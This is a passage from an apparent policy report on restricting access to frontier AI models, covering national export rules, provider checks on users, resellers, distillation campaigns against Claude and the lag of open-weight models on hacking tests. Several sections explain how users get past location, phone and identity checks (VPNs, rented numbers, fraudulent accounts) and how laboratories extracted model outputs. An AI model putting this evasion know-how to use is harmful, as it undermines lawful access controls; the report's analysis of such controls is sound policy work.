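China's controls on incoming models are much stricter. Its Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China, wherever the provider is. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, must notify other bodies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. Regulators had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Apple turned to Alibaba's models for AI features on iPhones sold in China.

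The Measures do not cover companies or research institutes that use a model internally without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory that can get an account can therefore study or distill an American model without breaking these rules. Beijing's blocking keeps ordinary Chinese consumers away from American models, probably more effectively than American rules do, but it leaves room for other users, including the laboratories that Washington most wants to exclude.

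### The powers side by side

The table leaves out sanctions, such as the EU's ban on AI services for Russian companies.

| Jurisdiction | Legal instrument | Does it cover served access? | Power to act at once against one company | Route of appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | ECRA and the EAR | Commerce acted as if it did in June 2026; no court has ruled | Yes, by is-informed letter | Narrow, because ECRA rules out most ordinary challenges |
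| European Union | Dual-Use Regulation 2021/821 | Doubtful; the rules on technical assistance may reach some answers about listed items | A national authority can notify an exporter, but only for a few weapons-related or repressive uses | National courts, which can refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice |
| Germany | Foreign Trade and Payments Act, section 6 | Yes on its wording, because it covers services | Yes, for six months, or longer if a regulation follows | Administrative courts |
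| United Kingdom | Export Control Act 2002 and Export Control Order 2008 | Only answers that contain controlled technology, unless ministers extend the rules by order | Ministers can notify an exporter about weapons uses, or about military and police users in listed countries | For a refused licence, an appeal to the department within 28 days, then judicial review |
| China: Export Control Law | Law of 2020 | Yes on its wording, because it covers services | Yes, by notice, on broad national security grounds | Administrative review, with no further appeal |
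| China: technology catalogue | Draft revision of October 2026 | No for restricted models; unclear for banned ones | The ministry can require registration by notice | Administrative review or a court |

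## How providers tell permitted users from forbidden ones

The provider has to decide which accounts to close, whatever law a government relies on. For most customers, it knows only what they entered at sign-up and what their devices transmit. The leading American developers were sorting users this way long before June 2026, because they refuse to serve China, Russia and some other countries even where no law requires it.

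### The companies' own rules

OpenAI publishes a list of countries where customers may use its API, and China was not on it in 2024. That June the company warned Chinese developers that it would block their traffic, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) described as enforcing an existing policy. The block was due to start on 9 July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July*. The block depended on where requests came from, so a Chinese company could still use the API from an office in Singapore.

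In September 2025, Anthropic barred from its models any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, wherever it operates. Anthropic had found that barred groups were gaining access through "subsidiaries incorporated in other countries", according to Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese owned entities* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports the company's concern that such subsidiaries could use its technology to further military applications.

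The exile news outlet Meduza compared archived versions of Anthropic's regional policy and found the May and November 2026 texts identical, although Russian media reported what looked like a new ban that November. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) announced that organisations under Russian control would lose access on 12 November, including through cloud platforms. A revised usage policy took effect that day, which Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes as mostly clarifying existing rules.

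According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), the regional policy bars:

- people who are physically in an unsupported region;
- companies registered there, along with their employees, even employees who work in a supported country;
- companies anywhere in which people or organisations from an unsupported region directly or indirectly hold a controlling stake.

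This is stricter than EU sanctions, which let a Russian company's subsidiary in Dubai buy AI services as long as the parent in Russia does not benefit. But the policy does not consider nationality. A Russian citizen who lives in Lyon and works for a French company may use Claude, though the June order would have barred her.

### What a sign-up form, a network address and a bank card reveal

The simplest check is to ask customers to declare their country. A false answer gives the provider grounds to close the account, but the question stops only people who answer honestly. A customer's declaration is also a poor legal defence in the United States, because BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed export even if the company did not know it was making one.

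A network address is harder to fake. Every request comes from an internet address, and commercial databases match addresses to countries, usually correctly for home and office connections. The check takes a fraction of a second and requires nothing from the user. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists other data that the company receives automatically, including the device's time zone and mobile operator.

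The IP address a provider sees belongs to the last machine the request passed through, so someone in Shanghai who uses a VPN can appear to be in Tokyo. Providers can block the addresses of well-known VPN services, but some services route traffic through ordinary households, whose addresses look like anyone else's. Anthropic evidently catches some VPN users, since people in Russia and other unsupported regions reported in early October 2026 that it had blocked them for using VPNs.

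Business customers also make permitted users harder to identify, because their requests often come from a server and not from the person typing. The Decoder describes a developer whom OpenAI had warned about traffic from unsupported regions. The developer wanted to comply, but had several API keys for different projects and could not tell which one the traffic was using.

Payment details are further evidence of a user's country. Anthropic has told customers that a card's billing address must match the card's country of origin. Banks normally check a cardholder's identity documents, so a foreign card is harder to get than a foreign network address. But the card identifies the payer, who may not be the user. A cousin in Toronto can pay for an account in Moscow, and free accounts need no card.

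According to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, new users must give a phone number from a supported location, and the company texts a code to it. The check shows that someone could read a message sent to that number when the account was opened. Websites rent out numbers to receive such codes, often for less than a dollar.

A determined user can pay to get past any one of these checks, but getting past all of them takes more care because the details have to match. An account with a Canadian card, a Canadian phone number, a Canadian network address and a laptop set to Beijing time will attract attention. Even when the checks work perfectly, they only locate a device, a bank and a phone number, so they would give the same results for the engineer in Lyon whether she was French, Russian or American.

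### Who owns the customer

A provider can look up where a company is registered and who holds its shares. Registers usually list direct shareholders, so ownership is harder to trace when the shareholder is a holding company in another country. Public records have also become less helpful. The EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to ownership registers in 2022, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it. Commercial databases supply some of the missing information.

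Share ownership can also be misleading. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is registered in the Cayman Islands and says global investors own about 60 per cent of it. A test based only on registration and majority ownership might let it through. But its head office is in Beijing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's current policy also covers companies headquartered in an unsupported region or controlled from one. Control is the hardest of these to establish from outside, because it can rest on a private agreement between shareholders.

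Checking who owns a company takes staff time, which is justified for a large contract but hardly for a monthly subscription. An employee of a barred company can buy a personal subscription with her own card, and the provider has no reason to ask where she works.

### Passports and selfies

Only documents can establish nationality, and providers have been reluctant to demand them. Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users photograph a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside firm, runs the check and holds the images. It rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital licences.

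Comparing a selfie with an identity document shows that the document belongs to the person presenting it, but not who will use the account later. Someone in a supported country can pass the check and then sell the password.

The check would also have been a poor way to apply the June order. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that driving licences in most American states do not show citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can get them. A passport does show it, but only about half of Americans have one. A foreign passport doesn't prove that its holder is a foreign person under the EAR, because that term excludes lawful permanent residents and refugees. To apply the order exactly, Anthropic would have needed immigration papers from many of its users. Employers already collect such papers when they hire, so a company can obey deemed-export rules for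 its own staff much more easily than for millions of customers.

State law discourages providers from collecting users' nationality before a federal order makes them do so. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses from discriminating against customers by citizenship or immigration status unless federal law requires it. A provider that sorted Californians by nationality would be protected only if a federal order required it to.

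It is not entirely clear whether Anthropic now collects citizenship data. HSF Kramer reports that the company updated its privacy policy to allow this while the controls were in force, presumably in order to comply. But Gizmodo dates the update to 8 June, four days before the order, and an Anthropic engineer said publicly that it had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos. Anthropic's own summary, *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), mentions confirming "your age or identity" but not citizenship. Both descriptions of the policy may be fair, since a company that asks for a passport also receives the holder's nationality.

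The updated policy took effect on 8 July and applies only to consumer accounts, not to businesses or developers who use the API. If Commerce repeated the June order, Anthropic could perhaps readmit individual Americans who uploaded a passport, but it would still have to rely on business customers to determine which of their own staff and users were permitted.

Reports from October 2026 suggest that a provider restricting access by location can block permitted users when it asks for proof of nationality. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collects complaints from people who said Anthropic blocked them as soon as they uploaded a Russian passport. One said he lived in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. Others wrote from Georgia and Armenia. The bans reportedly also affected people who lived outside Russia but had no residence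 permit elsewhere. This suggests that Anthropic may treat a Russian passport as evidence of living in Russia unless another document contradicts it. Anthropic has not commented on the complaints.

Users with Chinese passports reported mixed results. *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) includes one user's report of passing a check on 31 October and losing the account after a second review on 12 November, while others kept their access. These reports come from people who chose to post about their experience, and Anthropic has published no totals, so outsiders cannot tell how often it makes mistakes.

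Document checks also create a store of sensitive data. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* notes that the data include templates of users' facial geometry. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through one of its contractors. Legitimate customers may choose another provider to avoid that risk.

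### What an account's behaviour gives away

After sign-up, a provider can keep checking an account's behaviour and network address without asking the user for anything more. It can record when the account is active, how many devices use it, how heavily it is used, and whether its prompts resemble those of other accounts. Monitoring behaviour is the best way to catch someone who has bought a verified account, because the buyer will probably not use it as the seller did. It also helps enforce a ban on distillation, because the provider can look for the forbidden activity without knowing where the user is.

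Behaviour is much weaker evidence of a person's country. A Russian who has moved to Tbilisi probably writes in Russian, works with Russian clients and is in a time zone only an hour ahead of Moscow, so to the provider she may look very much like someone in Moscow using a VPN. The user in Georgia whom Meduza quotes received a letter stating that Anthropic's systems had detected "a large number of signals" and that staff had confirmed the finding. The letter did not name the signals. Anthropic has a reason to keep them secret, because users who knew them could avoid them, but this leaves an innocent user with nothing specific to dispute.

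Patterns also take time to appear, so a hacker who wants one piece of attack code may get it before the provider has seen enough to be suspicious.

### Cloud platforms, resellers and products built on a model

All of these checks work best on people who deal with the developer directly. Many users never do.

| How the user reaches the model | Who has an account with the developer | Who is best placed to identify the user |
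| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own app | The user | The developer |
| The developer's API | A business | The business |
| A cloud platform such as Amazon's or Google's | Often nobody, because the customer's account is with the cloud company | The cloud company knows its customer, and the customer knows its staff |
| A router or reseller | The reseller | The reseller, if it asks |
| A product with the model built in | The product's maker | The product's maker |

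Anthropic passes its rules down this chain by contract. Its Usage Policy covers customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, as well as the end users of products built on Claude. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require both business customers and their users to respect the list of supported regions. Its terms for customers on Google's Vertex cloud already contained the same limit (Anthropic 2024). These clauses make customers responsible for excluding forbidden users, but they do not give Anthropic the information it would need to check whether customers do so. Amazon, for example, has told customers of its Bedrock platform that it does not share their prompts with the developers whose models it hosts.

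A cloud company may also follow a different policy from the developer. When OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in July 2024, Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to eligible business customers there through its Azure cloud, from data centres outside the country. A Chinese company that lost its OpenAI account could still lawfully use the same model through Microsoft.

In June 2026 Lutnick addressed his order only to Anthropic, although Amazon and Microsoft were also selling Fable 5 and had contracts with some of its users. Reddie argues that controls on use shift responsibility from governments to firms, which become gatekeepers for strategically important technology. Reselling shifts it again, often to small companies that have fewer staff to check users and an interest in keeping them.

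To regain some control over intermediaries, OpenAI has since 20 November 2026 required services to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models. The rule covers model routers, which let a customer use many developers' models through one account, but not companies that only use a model inside their own apps. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), approved services must match OpenAI's safeguards, investigate suspected violations, and coordinate enforcement so that a user banned by one service cannot move to another.

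Huxiu's main example is b.ai, a router founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun. It lets customers log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously, and it has more than two million users. A service that doesn't know who its customers are can't easily investigate them, so Huxiu expects b.ai to either change substantially or give up OpenAI's models.

OpenAI can also ask intermediaries to attach a safety identifier, a scrambled code that stands for one end user, to each request. The company can then block that person without learning their name or cutting off everyone else on the same service. OpenAI can tell from the code that two requests came from the same user, but not the user's location or nationality. The approval rule affects only resellers that apply or that OpenAI detects, and someone who resells access from a pool of ordinary accounts looks like a group of customers.

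### The 2024 plan to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal was based on an executive order Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. It covered infrastructure as a service, meaning rented processing power, storage or networks on which customers run their own software.

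American providers would have had to work out which customers were foreign, collect their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and verify their identities. Banks have worked under broadly similar rules for two decades. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run the same checks, and providers would have had to stop dealing with resellers that refused. Providers would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

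Industry groups objected to the cost. They also warned that foreign customers would move to other countries' clouds rather than hand over their documents, and that serious criminals would use stolen identities. The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce apparently never issued a final rule. The duty to report AI training came from an order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation left Trump's own 2021 order in place, so that order could still support the identity checks.

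If the rule had taken effect, it would have done little to help Anthropic in June 2026. Someone who only sends prompts to Fable 5 cannot run her own software on Anthropic's machines, so she would not have been an infrastructure-as-a-service customer. The rule would have covered a laboratory that rented chips to train its own model. BIS's November 2026 rule partly overlaps with this one by requiring foreign data-centre operators to establish where their large customers are headquartered.

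### What error rates do to a ban

No provider has published how often its checks fail, so these figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 users and is forbidden to serve 1 per cent of them. Its check catches 95 per cent of the forbidden users and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others.

If a service has 1 million users and 10,000 of them are barred, a check that blocks 95 per cent of barred users and 2 per cent of permitted ones will block 9,500 barred users and miss 500. It will also block 19,800 permitted users. About two-thirds of the people who lose their accounts will therefore be permitted users, because permitted users outnumber barred ones by 99 to 1.

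The table applies the same check to two other bans. One covers a short list of named entities, whose staff make up 0.2 per cent of users. The other covers all foreign persons, who are assumed to make up 80 per cent. (Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States.)

| Illustration, 1,000,000 users | Short list of entities | 1 per cent barred | All foreign persons |
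| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barred users | 2,000 | 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Barred users blocked | 1,900 | 9,500 | 760,000 |
| Barred users missed | 100 | 500 | 40,000 |
| Permitted users blocked | 19,960 | 19,800 | 4,000 |
| Share of blocked users who were really barred | 9% | 32% | 99% |

The ban on all foreign persons looks the most accurate because nearly everyone it blocks is foreign. It still misses 40,000 foreign users, and giving each of them access could be a separate violation of the EAR. It also excludes 760,000 people, nearly all of them harmless, to reach the few officials fear. Those few are the most likely to get through, since a 95 per cent success rate across ordinary users is little evidence that the checks would catch an intelligence officer with a forged passport.

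The assumption of equal accuracy also favours the broad ban. A location check could plausibly reach 95 per cent accuracy at almost no cost, because most people don't hide their network address. A nationality check requires documents from everyone, including the 200,000 permitted Americans in the example, and many of them would not have the right document or would refuse to send it.

If the list of barred users is short and the provider automatically blocks everyone it flags, most of the people it blocks will be permitted users. In this case, there are few enough flags for people to review. Suppose reviewers clear 95 per cent of the wrongly flagged users and correctly confirm 95 per cent of the barred ones. The number of permitted users who lose access then falls from 19,960 to about 1,000, while the provider still blocks about 1,800 of the 2,000 barred users. The provider can also check customers'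 names against the list first, though a front company would pass that check.

Providers choose how strict a check to run, and the law gives them good reason to block too many people because, as with sanctions, they risk more by serving a barred customer than by refusing a permitted one. In the 1 per cent case, a stricter check might catch 99 per cent of the barred users but wrongly flag 10 per cent of the others. It would miss only 100 barred users instead of 500, but would block 99,000 permitted users instead of 19,800.

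With a list of approved users, the provider has to verify only the organisations on the list, rather than identify every forbidden user. Lutnick's exemption of 26 June also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, so Anthropic did not need to check their nationality.

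## What restricted users do instead

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, the engineer in Lyon could go back to the company's older Opus 4.8 that evening, because Lutnick's order covered only two models. The leading American developers do not offer any of their models to a laboratory in Beijing, but it can use them through an intermediary, train its own model on their answers, or download an open-weight model. How much a control limits the laboratory depends on how good these alternatives are and how soon they become available.

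### Use from barred countries

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not offer it in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) looked for signs of its use in preprints, the papers that scientists post online before peer review. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts from before the launch, trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals, and ran it on preprints posted up to March 2024.

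By August 2023, scientists had used ChatGPT on an estimated 22 per cent of preprints from China, against 11 per cent from countries where OpenAI offered it. Over the whole study period, after adjusting for month and subject, estimated use in countries where it was barred was 7.9 percentage points higher in biology and medicine, and 2.2 points higher in a second sample drawn mostly from physics, mathematics and computer science.

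A tool that polishes English is more useful to people who write it as a foreign language, so Chinese use might have been even higher without the ban. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was again higher where OpenAI barred access.

The researchers concluded that they had no evidence that restrictions reduce use. That is a fair reading, but the design could easily have missed an effect. More than 80 per cent of the preprints from barred countries were Chinese, so the study largely compares China with the rest of the world. The classifier uses only the wording of abstracts, so it cannot rule out that an author used a model other than ChatGPT. In the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT had no real competitor, the researchers found no significant difference between barred and permitted countries, but hardly any scientists were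 using it yet. In biology, the estimated rate of use was not far above the classifier's error rate of about 2 per cent.

The study shows that about a fifth of Chinese preprints carried signs of a tool, most likely ChatGPT, that OpenAI did not sell in China. In 2023, when this happened, the product was a free chatbot and providers checked users much less than they do now. Comparing Chinese use before and after July 2024, when OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China, would be a stronger test, except that Chinese scientists had good domestic models by then.

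### What resellers actually deliver

Unofficial resellers sell access to leading models without the developers' permission. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined the code published with papers at two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 used an unofficial reseller. The researchers also searched other published code for the same resellers and found 17 services in 187 papers, mostly by authors in China and other places where access is restricted.

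That figure is a minimum, because it leaves out everyone who published no code and all use outside research. Resellers often undercut the official price, so the figure may also include customers who came to save money rather than to evade restrictions.

The customers often got something worse than they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested three popular resellers against the official services. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google, but about 37 per cent through the resellers. They also used a fingerprinting method that identifies a model from how it answers, and 11 of 24 combinations of reseller and model failed the check. A failed check suggests, but does not prove, that the reseller substituted a cheaper model. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

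A ban can do some damage even when people get round it. A doctoral student who pays a reseller for access may unknowingly be using a much weaker model. A well-funded laboratory is harder to cheat because it can test the model it is given.

### Copying through distillation

Anthropic's February 2026 report on distillation gives the most detailed public numbers on how such laboratories get around a ban. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges it counted to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

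Anthropic says it made these attributions with high confidence, based on data about the requests and, in some cases, on what other companies had seen. It did not publish the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. Anthropic also had a stake in the findings, which it used in the same post to defend chip controls. Critics cite fast Chinese progress as evidence that the controls fail, and Anthropic replied that this progress depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models".

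Other American developers have made similar complaints. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get Gemini to reveal its reasoning, but it did not say who was behind it.

Nobody outside the accused companies can see how much the copied answers improved their models, but the quantities give some idea. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be 80 billion, or about 0.5 per cent of V3's training data. Distillation on this scale can't replace most of a model's training, but it can help in the last stage, when a developer teaches a model that already predicts text well to reason, write code and use tools. Anthropic says the three companies targeted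 those abilities.

In that last stage a modest number of answers can make a large difference. In DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model (2025), the same mid-sized model scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition for American school students when trained on R1's worked answers, but 47 per cent when trained by trial and error instead. The training on R1's answers used about 800,000 examples, a twentieth of the number of exchanges in Anthropic's count. Because DeepSeek owned R1, it could use the model's full reasoning, whereas American developers now hide most of their models' reasoning. According to Anthropic, both DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to get Claude to write its reasoning out.

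A known weakness of distillation is that the copy learns mostly what the copier asks about. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained models on ChatGPT's answers. Raters judged the copies about as good as ChatGPT, but the copies had barely improved on tasks that those answers did not cover. This matters for hacking because American providers filter out requests for attack code, so a distiller will collect few examples of it.

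### How far open-weight models trail

The easiest alternative for most restricted users is a model they can download. Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a test, finding the first closed model that scored as high, and counting the days between the two releases.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 trailed by 71 days in 2024, DeepSeek-R1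 by 130 in early 2025 and Kimi K3 by 95 in July 2026.

Some of the shortest estimates put open models about four months behind the leading ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one scale, estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from its earlier estimate of three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that a model can complete.

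The measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* sorts 17 benchmarks by whether their questions are public. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, probably because developers can train models, deliberately or not, on public questions. A restricted user with an unusual problem should expect a gap closer to eight to ten months.

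### Hacking ability and the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The June order was about hacking, where the gap between open and closed models was wider at first. Through most of 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured gaps of six to ten months. It later tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model performs like the best closed models from four months earlier on short exercises, but is almost seven months behind on longer simulated attacks.

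In mid-July, 37 days after Fable 5 came out, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested K3 on hacking and found it far behind the best models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. K3 didn't build an attack that took full control for any of them, while the best models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models.

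The Decoder suggested that reliance on distillation might explain the shortfall. This fits the Berkeley researchers' findings, but Moonshot's next model counts against it.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that it is the same base model with much more of the final stage of training. Before the release, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and the model's practice exercises, but kept the general coding material. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

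The cut had only a modest effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

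Removing the material lowered the new model's score by 9.5 points, but it still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. To exploit a flaw in a program, a model mostly has to understand the program, and Moonshot had trained K3.1 Pro heavily on code. A developer that wants to publish a strong coding model will therefore find it hard to avoid publishing a strong hacking model too. K3's weakness lasted about three months, and Moonshot overcame it without needing many examples of attacks, copied or otherwise.

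Moonshot avoided setting a new record among open models, but its restraint could have only a limited effect because DeepSeek's model had scored higher, and anyone who wanted a better model for hacking could download that one.

In December AISI tested K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5, one of the two models in the June order. They did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce had restored access to Mythos 5 only for an approved list of American organisations. Anyone could download K3.1 Pro from 4 November, 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

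By then the best closed models had advanced. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published a week earlier, reports that those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which officials had asked OpenAI in June to hold back, never solved it.

### How much time a control gains

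A control on access can deny a model only until something comparable is freely available, so the open-weight lag is a ceiling on the time it buys. The estimates for 2026 mostly fall between two and seven months:

| What the test measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Average since January | 4 months |
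| Length of task (Mozilla) | Overall trend | 4.4 months |
| Short hacking exercises (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Epoch AI also keeps a separate index for cybersecurity, on which Barry found the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, to be six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

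Restricting the two models in the June order could have held users back for at most about five months. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro was already ahead of Fable 5 when its weights came out, and customers could use it through Moonshot's API twelve days earlier. The order lasted 18 days, so even if it had worked perfectly, it would have covered only about an eighth of those five months.

A ban achieves less when its targets keep some access. If the ban had lasted the full 148 days and its targets had kept a quarter of their usual access through resellers and false accounts, they would have lost the equivalent of 111 days. That figure is fair for a distiller, who needs volume, but it greatly overstates the ban's effect on a hacker, who may need only one day's access.

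The lag would exist even without a government order, because developers keep their weights private. The order's added effect is that users can't use the models remotely while the lag lasts.

Unlike a one-off ban, a standing control that restricted every leading closed model on the day of its release would keep excluded users several months behind for as long as open models lagged. The benefit depends on how fast models improve. Mozilla's figures imply that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so with a 4.4-month lag, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If progress sped up, the same lag would mean a larger gap in ability. To get this benefit, though, officials would have to keep up with every release by every developer, including those outside the United States.

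Blocking distillation might also lengthen the lag. DeepSeek's experiment with R1 suggests that having good answers to copy helps a lot, but nobody has estimated the effect in months.

It is unclear whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. Mozilla found that open models were improving faster, with the length of the tasks they could complete doubling every 3.9 months. If that continued, they would catch up in under a year. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four. AISI's estimate fell between 2025 and July 2026 and then, in its judgement, held roughly steady. The future lag depends largely on whether a few mostly Chinese companies keep publishing the weights of their best models, which Beijing's October draft would let them do under automatic licences.

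### What a few months are worth

Supporters of access controls can accept all of this and still argue that even a few months' head start is valuable to people repairing software. AISI describes the lag as preparation time.

How much a five-month head start helps defenders depends on how quickly repairs reach users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser, whose developers publish the code for a security fix before most users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build working attacks against people who had not yet updated, covering six versions of the browser at roughly $1,000 each. Five months is plenty for a browser that updates itself every few weeks, but it helps little at a hospital whose machines run the same software for years.

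Discovering too many flaws at once can also overwhelm the people who have to deal with them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws made public in October 2026 and cites a report that emergency response teams were under strain. Lambert read the strain as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs, but expected the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

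Substitutes may also be less reliable than the models they replace. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated company attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. This matters little to an attacker who can keep retrying, because ten attempts at that success rate give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, and open models are cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long attack run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. But AISI's network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, each failed attempt would give defenders a chance to notice the attack.

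Scale is the hardest thing to replace. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, more than the memory of two standard eight-chip H100 servers. A criminal group could rent three such servers, which is far below the limit in BIS's November rule. A state that wanted thousands of copies searching for flaws at once would need vastly more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. A Chinese agency running an open model on that scale would compete with Chinese companies for scarce chips, whereas a stolen account would let it use an American company's chips.

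## What restrictions cost businesses, defenders and research

Most of the people who lost access in June 2026 were paying customers, security teams, government testers and Anthropic's own foreign engineers who were not trying to get round any rule. Some groups lost more time because of the order than others.

| Who | Time without Fable 5 | Time without Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary customers, American or foreign | 18 days | Never had it |
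| American organisations on Commerce's list of 26 June | 18 days | 14 days |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | 18 days | 14 days |
| Foreign partners in Project Glasswing | 18 days | More than 18 days |

### Customers

For 18 days, the engineer in Lyon had to use Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, which gave her weaker answers, and she lost whatever time she spent switching. Opus was also half the price of Fable 5, which cost $50 per million tokens of output, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). A company that had already moved an automated process to Fable 5 had to move it back in an evening, though few can have built much on a model that was three days old.

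That makes it hard to believe Legion LegalTech's claim, in its lawsuit, that the harm was "existential". Its argument that it lost ground to competitors is also weak, because Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 for them too. If Anthropic had been able to sort customers by nationality, far fewer people would have lost access, but Legion's developers in Canada would have fallen behind competitors whose staff were all American.

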